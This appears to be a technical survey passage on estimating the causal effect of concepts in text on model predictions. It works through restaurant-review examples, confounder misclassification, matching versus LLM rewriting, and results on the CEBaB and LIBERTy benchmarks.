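Neubrander and colleagues found the same problem with LEACE, a method that removes all linear information about a concept from an embedding. LEACE restored overlap in the simulated documents, but the bias remained at 0.11. By definition, a confounder helps predict the treatment, so removing everything that predicts the treatment removes the confounder too.

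In *One Concept at a Time*, Sood (2025) proposes finding a concept's direction in the embedding from pairs of texts edited to differ only in that concept. If the edits change only what a review says about the service, removing this direction should preserve information about the food. Sood includes checks that can reject the idea that a concept has a clean direction, and warns that the concept may also affect what remains of the embedding.

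### Rewriting the text twice

When the outcome is a model's prediction, the analyst can also run the model on rewritten texts instead of adjusting for the originals. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) do this in *RATE* for reward models, which score the quality of a chatbot's replies. A language model asked to rewrite a text may change more than the analyst asked for, and their method addresses this flaw.

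In one test, Reber and colleagues added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite each review so that it no longer did, changing nothing else. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, as if starting with a vowel had lowered its score by two points. When GPT-4o rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewritten versions gives an effect of zero, because neither has typos.

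The method assumes that the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and that their effect on the score adds to that of the concept. In another test, Reber and colleagues estimated the effect of review length on a sentiment classifier, which they expected to be close to zero. As they selected film reviews to make length and positive sentiment more correlated, the raw difference changed substantially and the estimate from a single rewrite became more negative, but the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero.

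## Reviews with missing labels: unmeasured and misclassified concepts

If nobody has labelled the food in the earlier collection of 1,000 reviews, the analyst can't hold it fixed. The path service ← U → food → text → prediction stays open, and the estimated effect of service is the raw difference of 0.50 instead of the true 0.20. Wood-Doughty, Shpitser and Dredze (2018) point out in *Challenges of Using Text Classifiers for Causal Inference* that the effect is not identified without data on the confounder, so collecting more reviews without food labels doesn't help.

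Food is easier to recover than most unmeasured confounders because reviewers write about it. An analyst can pay people to label the reviews or can train a classifier to do it, but the classifier's mistakes leave the back-door path partly open.

### A food label that is right 90% of the time

Suppose a classifier labels the food correctly in 90% of the reviews, and its mistakes don't depend on anything else in the review. Stratifying on its labels gives these average predictions:

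| | Service praised | Service criticised | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "food praised" | 0.79 (370 reviews, 97% praise the food) | 0.45 (130 reviews, 69%) | 0.34 |
| Labelled "food criticised" | 0.45 (130 reviews, 31%) | 0.11 (370 reviews, 3%) | 0.34 |

The estimate is 0.34, so labels that are 90% correct remove only about half of the original bias of 0.30. Reviews with the same label still differ in how often they praise the food. Of the 130 reviews in the upper right cell, 40 actually criticise it, because most reviews that criticise the service criticise the food too. At 95% accuracy the estimate would be 0.28, and at 80% it would be 0.42. *Considerations related to vaping as a possible gateway into cigarette smoking* quotes a similar warning from epidemiology that error rates as low as 10% can prevent adequate control of confounding.

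The estimate of 0.34 lies between the raw difference and the true effect. The epidemiologist Sander Greenland argued in 1980 that adjusting for a mislabelled confounder has this result. Ogburn and VanderWeele later found exceptions, but proved that the result holds when the confounder has two values and affects the outcome in the same direction whether or not the treatment is present. An analyst can't check directly that the direction is the same without the true labels. But Peña (2020), in *On the Monotonicity of a Nondifferentially Mismeasured Binary Confounder*, proved that it is whenever the same pattern appears with the imperfect labels. The pattern appears here, since in both columns predictions are higher for reviews labelled "food praised". The true effect is therefore at most 0.34.

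Peña also drew 10,000 sets of probabilities at random. The adjusted estimate lay between the raw difference and the true effect in 94% of them, although only about half of the sets met the condition. It was usually closer to the raw difference. *A general condition for bias attenuation by a nondifferentially mismeasured confounder* (2024) also examines when imperfect adjustment is better than none.

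All these results assume that the labelling mistakes depend only on the confounder. A classifier that reads the whole review may violate this assumption. Suppose it always labels the food correctly when the review praises both food and service or criticises both, but guesses at random in the 200 mixed reviews. It is again right 90% of the time, but the estimate is now 0.14, below the true effect. The label is now a common effect of food and service, so holding it fixed creates collider bias. Peña's check still passes, because predictions are higher for "food praised" in both columns, so we would wrongly conclude that the true effect is at most 0.14.

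Strictly, any label a classifier derives from the text is a descendant of the text, so it belongs to the forbidden set. A perfect food label is still harmless because it always equals the food variable. If the labels are imperfect, the analyst needs to know both how many reviews the classifier gets wrong and which ones.

### Correcting for the classifier's errors

If the mistakes depend only on the food and the analyst knows how common they are, the analyst can correct for them with algebra. Of the 500 reviews that praise the service, 370 have the label "food praised". If n of the 500 really praise the food, then 0.9n + 0.1(500 − n) = 370, so n is 400. Applying the same calculation to the sums of the predictions recovers all four averages in the original table, and therefore the true effect of 0.20. Pearl described this method, called *matrix adjustment*, in 2010.

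The result is very sensitive to the assumed accuracy. Suppose the analyst checks 200 labels by hand and finds 180 correct. The 95% confidence interval for the accuracy runs from about 86% to 94%. The estimated effect is 0.07 if we assume 86% accuracy and 0.27 if we assume 94%.

Wood-Doughty and colleagues found similar instability when they tested matrix adjustment on simulated data and Yelp reviews, with errors in the treatment instead of the confounder. For Yelp, the treatment was whether a review had a high or low star rating, and the outcome was whether any reader had marked it as useful. They hid the true ratings for most of the reviews and trained a classifier to predict them from the words.

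The corrected estimates varied enormously. On the simulated data, treating the classifier's labels as correct worked better, probably because the classifier was almost perfect. Wood-Doughty and colleagues say the corrected estimates are unstable because the correction can divide by very small probabilities and relies on error rates estimated from a fairly small training set. They suggest using the method to find a range of possible effects instead of a single estimate. Epidemiologists call this approach quantitative bias analysis. *Quantitative Bias Analysis for a Misclassified Confounder* (Nab, Groenwold and colleagues, 2020) compares it for estimates based on weighting and on regression.

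The analyst may instead have correct labels for some reviews and none for the rest. Wood-Doughty and colleagues tested this case too, again for the treatment. They filled in each missing value 20 times at random, using probabilities estimated from the text and the other variables, and averaged the resulting effects. This method worked best overall, but the Yelp estimates got worse when the outcome was left out of the variables used to fill the gaps. The method assumes that, given everything recorded, whether a label is missing doesn't depend on its true value. An analyst can ensure this for food labels by choosing at random which reviews people label.

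### A hidden confounder that reverses two effects

An analyst can label food later, but may not know that some other confounder exists. Gat and colleagues prove a theorem about how badly an unknown confounder can mislead the analyst. The theorem concerns *order-faithfulness*, which requires an explanation method, on average over datasets, to rank two concept changes in the same order as their true effects. A method can meet this requirement even if its estimates of the effects are wrong.

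In the theorem, a *non-causal* method is any method whose results depend only on the collected texts, the model's predictions for them, and the labels of the treatment concept. The raw difference in average predictions is one example. Gat and colleagues show how to start from any such method and any data-generating process and construct a slightly different process and a different model for which the method ranks two effects in the wrong order.

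The review example shows how the proof works. The model's true effects are 0.5 for food and 0.2 for service, and the raw differences of 0.62 and 0.50 rank them correctly. Now add a hidden variable H that determines the opinion of the food, so that H = 1 for exactly those reviews that criticise it. Replace the model with one that makes the same predictions except for two changes:

- it adds 0.6 if the review criticises the food;
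- it subtracts 0.6 if H = 1.

In every collected review, either both changes apply or neither does, so the predictions stay the same. The explanation method receives the same data as before and must again rank food above service.

But an intervention on the food doesn't change H. Setting the food from criticised to praised removes the added 0.6 and leaves the subtraction as it was. The effect of food is therefore 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, while the effect of service is still 0.2. In general, if the two effects differ by d, the proof shifts the larger one by 2d. (Gat and colleagues print the two changes with the opposite signs, which would increase the larger effect. Swapping the signs gives the reversal that the theorem needs.)

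This construction is artificial in two ways. H determines the food completely, so there is no overlap, and adjustment would fail even if someone measured H. The new model also receives H and the food directly, whereas a real text model receives only the text. Gat and colleagues acknowledge this "oracle" access and suggest that H could instead modify the text before it reaches the model.

For a more realistic example with ordinary text models, suppose every review that praises the food is warm in tone and every other review is flat, because the reviewer's temperament determines both. One model responds to comments about the food, and another responds only to tone. Their predictions could be identical for every collected review, even though comments about the food have no effect on the second model's predictions. An analyst could tell the models apart by writing a warm review that complains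 about the food and running both on it. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only methods that use predictions for the collected texts.

The definition of a non-causal method also covers matching and back-door adjustment if classifiers derive all the concept labels from the texts, because these methods then use only the texts, the predictions and the treatment labels. The theorem therefore applies to them too, and a hidden confounder can reverse their rankings.

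### The condition on counterfactual methods

According to the other half of the theorem, methods based on approximate counterfactual texts are order-faithful for every data-generating process. The proof is short because the result follows mostly from the definition. Gat and colleagues call a text an *approximated counterfactual* if the model's prediction for it equals the prediction for the true counterfactual plus an error that averages zero. The average of the estimated effects therefore equals the concept effect, and methods that get the effects right on average also rank them correctly on average.

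This result applies to rewritten or matched texts only if their errors average zero, which the theorem doesn't show. Reber and colleagues found evidence that the errors don't, both in tests with typos, where GPT-4o made corrections nobody asked for, and in chatbot replies. They had GPT-4o reverse the sentiment of each chatbot reply and then reverse it back. The twice-rewritten replies had the same sentiment as the originals, but a reward model gave them a different distribution of scores, so the rewriting must have changed something else.

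A method can still be order-faithful when its errors don't average zero. In the review example, the effect of food is 0.3 larger than the effect of service, so the ranking stays correct as long as the average error for service exceeds the average error for food by less than 0.3. Suppose a language model edits the review to make the waiter friendlier but also makes the whole review more positive, which raises the prediction by another 0.35. The estimated effect of service would then be 0.55, and service would rank above food if the estimate for food was accurate.

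Matching is a counterfactual method in the theorem's sense only if the adjustment set is valid and its labels are correct, because otherwise the errors generally won't average to zero.

### Replacing a missing concept with pseudo-concepts

*MCCE* (Gao and Chen, 2024) proposes a method for collections in which some concepts have no labels. The method starts with an embedding of each review and removes everything that a linear regression on the labelled concepts can predict. The remainder forms several *pseudo-concepts*, meant to replace the missing labels. A second linear regression then predicts the output of the model being explained from the labelled concepts and the pseudo-concepts.

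They tested the method on CEBaB by hiding every combination of one or two of the four concepts. They compared the estimated effects with the actual changes in the model's predictions when people edited reviews to change one concept. The table gives the average distance between the two, so lower is better.

| Explained model | Concepts hidden | Approx | S-Learner | Causal Proxy Model | MCCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
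| BERT | one | 1.52 | 1.10 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| BERT | two | 1.52 | 1.29 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| RoBERTa | one | 1.48 | 1.15 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| RoBERTa | two | 1.48 | 1.30 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3 | one | 1.32 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3 | two | 1.32 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

MCCE did better than S-Learner, the regression on concept labels alone, in every row. It did about as well as the Causal Proxy Model but needs only ordinary reviews for training, rather than human-edited ones.

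In a least-squares regression, the pseudo-concepts do not reduce the bias from the missing concepts, although Gao and Chen conclude that they do. The pseudo-concepts are uncorrelated with the labelled concepts, so, like an embedding with the concept removed, they leave the confounded coefficients unchanged.

The improvement probably comes from how MCCE estimates individual effects. It takes the regression's prediction for a review with the changed label and subtracts the explained model's actual prediction for the original review. Any error in the regression's prediction becomes part of the estimate. The pseudo-concepts reduce this error because they contain details of the particular review. This improves the estimates for individual reviews, but their average is as confounded as before.

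### How strong a missing concept would have to be

An analyst who can't label a concept can still ask how much bias it could cause. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2025), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, adapt a general bound on omitted variable bias to text. They study how one feature of a text affects its readers while the rest of the text stays the same. Any manageable summary of the rest leaves something out, and the resulting bias is at most

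σ × ν × C_Y × C_D

The analyst can estimate the first two factors, σ and ν. σ is the typical error in predicting the outcome from the feature and the summary. ν is the typical size of the weights that make texts with and without the feature comparable, and it becomes large when overlap is poor. The analyst has to choose the other two factors. C_Y describes how much the omitted language would add to the prediction of the outcome, and C_D describes how much it would add to the weights.

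The same bound applies to reviews with no food labels. For simplicity, suppose each prediction equals the average for its combination of food and service. Predicting it from service alone then gives a σ of 0.2. Half the reviews praise the service, so each review has a weight of 2, and ν is 2. C_Y is 1 because food would explain all the remaining variation in the predictions. With food labels, the average squared weight would rise by 56%, from 4 to 6.25, and C_D is the square root of this increase, 0.75. The bound is 0.2 × 2 × 1 × 0.75 = 0.30, which is exactly the bias in this example, so the true effect must lie between 0.20 and 0.80.

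Without food labels, the analyst doesn't know that C_Y × C_D is 0.75. Lin and colleagues therefore also report a *robustness value*, the size of the estimate divided by σν. The true effect must have the same sign as the estimate unless C_Y × C_D is larger than this value. In the example the robustness value is 0.50 / 0.40 = 1.25, which is more than 0.75, so the estimate has the correct sign. If praise of the service instead lowered the prediction by 0.1, the raw difference would be +0.20 and the robustness value would be only 0.5. Because 0.5 is less than 0.75, leaving out food could reverse the sign, and in this case it would, since the true effect is negative and the estimate is positive.

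An analyst can choose plausible values for C_Y and C_D by leaving out a labeled concept, such as noise, and calculating its contribution. This is informative only if the unmeasured concept is no more important than the labeled one.

Lin and colleagues did this with Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs, semaglutide and tirzepatide. They estimated how the choice of drug affected the chance of losing more than 5% of body weight, and compared their estimates with a clinical trial. For one summary of the posts, they left out word categories such as exercise and healing. They also masked drug names, body weights, and words such as "gain" and "loss" in the posts. The lower bound on the estimate stayed positive each time, but it doesn't account for sampling error. The confidence intervals were wide for every summary and included both zero and the trial result.

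They also tested the method on Amazon reviews with simulated outcomes that depended on ten word categories. As they adjusted for more categories, from two to all nine others, the estimates moved closer to the true effects. Overlap worsened slightly, but the robustness value increased because the outcome predictions improved more.

### Back-door adjustment as a way to train classifiers

Some papers use the name "back-door adjustment" for a method of training classifiers. Landeiro and Culotta (2017), in *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints*, predict whether Twitter users live in New York or Los Angeles from their tweets. If most of the New Yorkers in the training data are women, a classifier may learn to treat words that women use more often as signs of New York. Its accuracy then drops on users with a different mix of men and women in each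 city.

To prevent this, they include gender as an input during training. For a new user, whose gender the classifier doesn't know, they average over both genders:

P(Y | X) = Σ_z P(Y | X, Z = z) P(Z = z)

Here Y is the city, X the tweets and Z the gender. The formula looks like Pearl's, but with the whole text in place of the treatment concept and the true label in place of the prediction. The adjustment makes the classifier rely less on gendered words, but it doesn't measure how much gender, or any other concept, affects a classifier's predictions.

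Errors in the confounder's labels weaken this method too. With correct gender labels, the method raised the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from 0.79 to 0.85 on test data where gender and city were less strongly related than in training. Landeiro and Culotta then deliberately mislabelled some users. The standard deviation of the F1 score as the relation between gender and city changed rose from 0.028 with correct labels to 0.052 with 10% of the labels wrong and 0.062 with 20% wrong.

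Their remedy uses the gender classifier's error rate to estimate the true correlation between gender and city, then changes gender labels until the correlation in the training data matches this estimate. When the classifier had an F1 score of 0.78, the remedy reduced the standard deviation from 0.064 to 0.021. With an F1 score of 0.56, it raised the standard deviation from 0.072 to 0.124.

Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, applied the training method to a classifier that detects drug abuse in extracts from clinical notes. The 4,405 extracts came from two sources, and the labels recorded drug abuse in 41% of extracts from the first and 20% from the second. The researchers varied these proportions between training and testing. The adjusted classifier was more accurate than an ordinary one when drug abuse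 became relatively more common in the second source, and slightly less accurate when the proportions shifted the other way.

Ding and colleagues call the graph behind this method "non-causal". Higher accuracy after a shift is indirect evidence that a classifier depends less on the source of a note. To measure that dependence directly, an analyst would have to choose a concept that differs between the sources, such as a boilerplate opening, and estimate its effect on both classifiers' predictions.

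## Tests against known effects: edited reviews and generated documents

Testing an estimate for a real model requires running the model on counterfactual texts, which two benchmarks supply. For CEBaB, people edited restaurant reviews. For LIBERTy, a program changed one concept in a set of equations, and a language model wrote a new document from the result. Explanation methods rank very differently on the two benchmarks. Rewriting the text with a language model gave the best estimates on CEBaB but did worse than every kind of matching on LIBERTy.

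### Restaurant reviews edited by people

Abraham and colleagues started with 2,299 reviews of 1,084 restaurants from the booking website OpenTable. They asked crowdworkers to change one aspect of a review, for example by making the service good or removing any opinion about the noise, and to leave the rest unchanged. The originals and edited versions together came to 15,089 texts. Five crowdworkers labelled each text's opinion of the four aspects, and five rated the whole text from one to five stars.

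In 99% of the edits, most labellers gave the edited aspect the value the editor intended. Two texts form an *edit pair* if they come from the same original review and their labels differ in only one aspect. The difference between a model's predictions on the two texts is a reference for the individual concept effect.

Edit pairs also show how people's ratings respond to each aspect. Changing the service from negative to positive raised people's ratings by 0.98 stars on average. The same change raised the predicted rating by 1.42 stars in the BERT model that Abraham and colleagues had trained on the reviews. For food, the increases were 1.84 and 1.90 stars. Service therefore seems to affect BERT's predictions more than it affects people's ratings. A good explanation of BERT should recover the 1.42-star change in its predictions rather than the 0.98-star change in people's ratings.

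### Documents written from equations

LIBERTy contains the CVs and medical posts described earlier, along with interviews in which a human resources officer questions a nurse. The explained model predicts from an interview whether the nurse will experience no violence, verbal violence or physical violence at work. Together, the three collections have 3,247 pairs of texts for testing, and the average text is more than 300 words long.

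Toker and colleagues create each counterfactual document in three steps that Pearl proposed:

1. Keep the random noise, the persona and the template that produced the original document.
2. Set the chosen concept to its new value.
3. Recompute every concept that this one affects, and have GPT-4o write the document again.

One of their examples is James, an African American nurse who works in the psychiatric department. The equations number the departments from 0 to 3, with intensive care as 1 and psychiatry as 2. For an African American nurse, the department is

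0.4 + 0.5 × male + noise

rounded to a whole number. Suppose the noise for James is 0.8. His value is 1.7, which rounds to 2. If James were a woman, the value would be 1.2, which rounds to 1, so the nurse in the counterfactual interview works in intensive care. With noise of 1.3, both values would round to 2 and the nurse would stay in psychiatry.

The reference effect is exact because the equations and GPT-4o are the process that generates the texts. Any difference between the two documents counts as part of the effect, even if GPT-4o rewords a sentence unrelated to gender or the department.

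Thirteen annotators checked whether the texts were realistic. They could find or infer 100% of the intended concept values in the medical posts and 98% in the interviews, but only 85% in the CVs. Toker and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o leaves out socially sensitive details when it writes CVs. This makes the CVs less realistic, but it doesn't make the reference effects wrong, because if GPT-4o leaves out an applicant's race, changing the race has less effect on the text given to the explained model.

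### How the benchmarks score an estimate

Both benchmarks compare the estimated effect with the reference effect for one text at a time, then average over texts and concept changes. An effect is a list of changes in probability, one for each class the model can predict. Three distances compare the two lists:

- The *L2 distance* is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between them.
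- The *cosine distance* compares only their directions. It is 0 if the directions are the same and 2 if they are opposite.
- The *norm difference* compares only their overall sizes.

Suppose an edit moves 0.3 of the probability from four stars to five. The table shows how four estimates of this effect score under each distance.

| Estimated effect | L2 distance | Cosine distance | Norm difference |
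|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 moves from four stars to five | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 moves from four stars to five | 0.42 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 0.3 moves from three stars to five | 0.42 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.3 moves from five stars to four | 0.85 | 2 | 0 |

The distances treat star ratings as unordered categories, so the third estimate would score the same if the probability moved from one star to five. Gat and colleagues average the three distances into a single error, as do Toker and colleagues. This error is useful for comparing methods on the same data, but an error of 0.5 doesn't mean that an estimate is off by half a star.

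Scoring individual texts puts adjustment at a disadvantage, because adjustment estimates an average. Suppose an analyst matches reviews on a valid adjustment set and estimates the concept effect correctly. Predictions for reviews with the same labels still vary, with a standard deviation of s. The matched review and the true counterfactual are different reviews with the same labels, so the difference between their predictions has a standard deviation of about 1.41s. Averaging ten matches reduces this to 1.05s, and no number of matches can bring it below s. A method can therefore have a large error on these benchmarks even if it estimates the concept effect correctly. A rewriter avoids much of this error by keeping most of the original review.

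LIBERTy's second measure is a version of order-faithfulness for individual texts. For each text, Toker and colleagues take two concept changes, such as a different gender and a different age, and subtract one effect from the other for each class. They do this for the reference effects and for the estimates, then calculate the fraction of signs that agree. A perfect method scores 1, and guessing the signs at random would give about 0.5.

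### Removing a concept from the model

Some methods change the model's internal representation of a text instead of the text itself. Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021), in *CausaLM*, did this by training BERT further to remove a concept from its representations.

During this training, BERT continues its usual tasks, such as predicting hidden words. A classifier also learns to predict the treatment concept from BERT's representation, while the training changes BERT to make this classifier fail. A second classifier learns to predict a *control concept*, a possible confounder, and the training changes BERT to help this one succeed. The researchers then train one classifier on the altered BERT and another on the ordinary BERT. The estimated effect is the difference between their predictions.

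Control concepts have the same purpose as an adjustment set. If women in the training texts are angry more often than men, removing information about gender from a model may also remove some information about anger. Training the model to keep predicting anger should prevent this.

Feder and colleagues tested the method on effects they could measure directly. For gender and race, they used 33,738 sentences generated from templates, such as "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym", and a classifier that predicts the person's mood. They measured the reference effect by swapping the name and pronouns. For adjectives, they deleted every adjective from product and film reviews. They repeated each test on data in which they had made the concept correlate with the label. The table also includes the raw difference in average predictions and INLP, a method that repeatedly finds directions in the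 representation that predict the concept and removes them.

| Concept | Correlation with the label | Reference | CausaLM | Raw difference | INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | weak | 0.397 | 0.385 | 0.010 | not tested |
| Adjectives | strong | 0.634 | 0.603 | 0.126 | not tested |
| Gender | almost none | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.020 | 0.313 |
| Gender | moderate | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.057 | 0.437 |
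| Race | almost none | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.080 | 0.591 |
| Race | moderate | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.190 | 0.650 |

CausaLM's estimates were within 0.04 of the reference in every row, while INLP greatly overestimated the effects of gender and race. Feder and colleagues suggest this is because INLP has no control concepts, so it also removes information about other concepts.

The comparison with the raw difference is less convincing. The reference adds up the absolute changes in the class probabilities for each text before averaging over texts, whereas the raw difference averages the predictions first. Deleting the adjectives may make a glowing review look less positive and a scathing one less negative. These changes add up in the reference but cancel in the raw difference, so the raw difference could be close to zero even without confounding.

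Absolute changes can also inflate CausaLM's own estimates. Two classifiers trained on different versions of BERT will disagree slightly for reasons unrelated to the concept, and taking absolute values keeps these disagreements from cancelling out. This may be why the smallest effect in the table, 0.014, came out about three times too large. The method also requires training a new version of the model it explains, so it can't be used on a model available only through its outputs.

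LEACE needs no additional training. It makes the smallest change to the representation that removes all linear information about the concept, then compares the model's predictions before and after. Toker and colleagues tested it only on the medical posts, where removing a symptom corresponds to a patient who doesn't have it. Removing gender from a CV does not correspond to changing it from male to female.

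### Results on the edited reviews

Abraham and colleagues first used CEBaB to compare seven methods for explaining BERT. Approx, the simple baseline that matches reviews on concept labels predicted by classifiers, did best overall, ahead of CausaLM and the raw difference. INLP tied with Approx on cosine distance, which ignores the size of an effect and so doesn't penalise overestimates.

CausaLM was at a disadvantage in this test. Abraham and colleagues gave it only one control concept, the one most correlated with the treatment concept, but the causal graph for CEBaB requires holding three concepts fixed. CausaLM also estimates only the effect of removing a concept from the review, so it can't distinguish making the service good from not mentioning it.

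The poor result for the raw difference is some evidence for adjustment. But the raw difference gives the same estimate for every review, which would be a disadvantage here even without confounding.

Gat and colleagues then tested rewriting and several kinds of matching on five models. For rewriting, they prompted ChatGPT to change one concept and hold the confounding concepts fixed. They also trained T5, a much smaller language model, on pairs of original and human-edited reviews.

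Their own matching method uses an *encoder*, a model that computes an embedding of each text, and picks the candidate whose embedding is most similar to that of the review in question. The candidate must have the new value of the treatment concept. To train the encoder, they collected four kinds of text for each review:

- ChatGPT's edits of the review that change the treatment concept correctly;
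- other reviews with the new value of the treatment concept and the same values of the adjustment set;
- ChatGPT's edits that change the wrong concept;
- other reviews whose values of the adjustment set differ.

Training makes the encoder rank these texts by similarity in the order listed. This *learned matching* uses ChatGPT only during training. Explaining a prediction then requires only a search through the candidates, which is up to 1,000 times faster than rewriting.

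The table gives the average error over the five models and 24 concept changes, using either one substitute text per review or the average of ten.

| Method | One text | Ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by T5, trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Rewriting by ChatGPT, shown three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Rewriting by ChatGPT, no examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Learned matching | 0.52 | 0.46 |
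| Exact matching on predicted concepts (Approx) | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Matching by general similarity of the texts | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Matching with an encoder trained to predict ratings | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Random review with the new value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Rewriting had about half the error of exact matching. Exact matching holds the other three concepts fixed, but it was only a little better than choosing a random review with the new value. Differences in wording between reviews add to the error of both methods, so the small gain doesn't mean that confounding is unimportant. Matching on the propensity score did worse than random choice.

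Learned matching depended heavily on the candidates. Gat and colleagues had only about 730, all original reviews. When they added the human-edited counterfactuals, the error of learned matching with one match fell from 0.52 to 0.09, lower than any rewriter's. The encoder could match the right text when it was among the candidates, but no real collection contains such texts.

Averaging ten texts helped every method. For exact matching, the L2 distance fell by 17%. The calculation with s above gives a fall of 26%, but some combinations of labels probably had fewer than ten reviews to average. Adding more matches doesn't help indefinitely, because each new one is less similar to the original. For learned matching, the error was lowest with around 20 matches, and with 100 it was about as high as with one.

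The encoder trained to predict star ratings did no better than random choice overall, but it made different errors. Its average L2 distance was lower (0.75 against 0.89), while its cosine distance was higher (0.73 against 0.60). We would expect this if the encoder mostly found reviews with a similar rating. The explained model gives such reviews similar predictions, so the estimated effects are too small, much as they are when the text is held fixed, and their direction is unreliable.

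*Causal Proxy Models for Concept-based Model Explanations* (Wu et al., 2022) combines matching with training. Wu and colleagues train a second model to reproduce the explained model's predictions for ordinary reviews. They also add a marker to a review, such as one for "service becomes positive", and train the second model to reproduce the explained model's prediction for an approximate counterfactual of that review. The counterfactual can be a human edit or another review with the right labels.

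Wu and colleagues report that their method outperforms earlier ones on CEBaB with both kinds of counterfactual. Training on matched reviews probably works because the second model sees many pairs and learns the average prediction over possible matches, which has much the same effect as averaging ten matches. Gat and colleagues object that this method needs a separate second model for each model it explains, whereas theirs can reuse one set of rewritten or matched texts for any number of models.

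Gat and colleagues also built a test from tweets about five subjects, including abortion and climate change. GPT-4 rewrote tweets to suggest a different age, gender or job for the writer, and the reference effects were calculated from these versions. Rewriting by ChatGPT had an average error of 0.39, compared with 0.59 for learned matching and 0.66 for random choice. The test favoured rewriting, however, because GPT-4 is closely related to ChatGPT, and because every candidate match was about a different subject from the original tweet, so no matching method could hold the subject fixed.

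### Results on the generated documents

Toker and colleagues tested similar methods on LIBERTy, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the rewriter. Each matching method averaged three matches from a set of 500 texts. Except for LEACE, the scores are averages over three collections and five explained models.

| Method | Error (lower is better) | Order-faithfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching with an encoder trained to predict the label | 0.34 | 0.74 |
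| Matching on predicted probabilities of the concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Exact matching on predicted concepts (Approx) | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching by general similarity of the texts | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Rewriting by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| LEACE (medical posts only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Rewriting did worse than all the matching methods. Its order-faithfulness was 0.49, so it ranked pairs of concept changes no better than chance. It did worst on the medical posts, with an error of 0.67 and an order-faithfulness of 0.36. LEACE did no worse than rewriting on those posts, although Toker and colleagues could apply it to fewer models.

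The best method was matching with an encoder trained to predict the label, which had done no better than random choice on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues think that training on the label helps the encoder find more meaningful matches, but this doesn't explain why the method failed on CEBaB's restaurant reviews.

Its success came partly from explaining models that resemble its encoder, a version of the language model DeBERTa. When the explained model was also a DeBERTa trained on the same label, the error was 0.16, against 0.38 for exact matching. For GPT-4o, which had no training on these labels, the error was 0.48, against 0.53. The advantage is therefore likely to be much smaller than average when the explained model is a large general-purpose one.

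Toker and colleagues also compared four rewriting prompts, using the CVs and three models trained on them.

| What the prompt asked for | Error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Change the concept, with no other instruction | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Hold all other concepts fixed | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Hold the confounders fixed | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Hold the confounders fixed and let the mediators vary | 0.57 | 0.54 |

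They describe the last prompt as the best and use it in all their other experiments. In theory it is the right one for a total effect, but by their own scores it came third on both measures. Another choice would have made little difference, because even the best-performing prompt did much worse than matching. Telling the rewriter to hold something fixed does help, since the prompt with no such instruction did worst.

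Toker and colleagues also ranked the concepts by the size of their average effects, which for some purposes matter more than the effects on a single text. Matching again did best. For GPT-4o reading CVs, the three most influential concepts were work experience, education and race. Both the best matching method and rewriting identified the first two but missed race, so an auditor who relied on either could have overlooked the concept that mattered most for fairness.

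The benchmark can also measure how strongly each model responds to a concept. In the nurse interviews, changing the gender shifted GPT-4o's predicted probabilities by a total of 0.59, compared with 1.27 for the label in the equations. Toker and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's weak responses to demographic concepts to training meant to reduce bias. But GPT-4o was never given the labels, so there was no reason to expect its predictions to reproduce an invented effect of gender. Changing race also had a larger effect on GPT-4o's predictions than on the label (0.72 against 0.48), so its responses to demographic concepts aren't always weak.

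### Why rewriting won on one benchmark and lost on the other

Toker and colleagues argue that CEBaB rewards a method for imitating human editors. Crowdworkers and language models both change only a small part of the text. On short reviews, their edits are often similar, so the explained model's predictions are similar too. A LIBERTy counterfactual instead follows from the equations, which the rewriter doesn't have.

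The rewriter has the same difficulty with James as with the patient's sore throat. According to the equations, if nurses like him were women, most would work in intensive care and the rest would stay in psychiatry. The noise determines which group he would be in, and nothing in his interview reveals it.

Matching can get the proportions right even if the analyst doesn't know the equations. Nothing in the graph affects a nurse's gender, so the analyst can compare men with women without holding the department fixed. The women in the collection then work in intensive care as often as the equations imply. However, Toker and colleagues also held the department fixed when they applied exact matching. Two of the rewriting prompts used the confounders from the causal graph, but none of the matching methods did, so the scores don't show how well matching on a valid adjustment set would have worked.

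Wrong guesses about mediators can't fully explain why rewriting did poorly. On the CVs, exact matching and the prompt that held all other concepts fixed both wrongly blocked the mediators, yet exact matching had a lower error, 0.46 against 0.54. The comparison is rough, because the first figure is an average over five models and the second over three, and because matching averaged three texts.

The source of the substitute texts may also have mattered. GPT-4o wrote both the matched texts and the reference texts, and three of the explained models were trained on such texts. Gemini wrote the rewritten texts and may describe the same concept in different words. If so, rewriting should do relatively better at explaining GPT-4o, which was not trained on the collection. The evidence is mixed. The gap in error between rewriting and exact matching was 0.12 for DeBERTa and only 0.05 for GPT-4o, but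 the gap in order-faithfulness was about the same for both.

The two benchmarks also define the effect differently. CEBaB's editors changed one aspect of a review and tried to keep everything else the same, so their edits are a good reference for how a model responds to what a review says about the service. The edits leave out how a friendlier waiter might have led the customer to write more warmly about the whole evening. Rewriting has a natural advantage when the analyst wants to measure only the effect of what the review says about the service.

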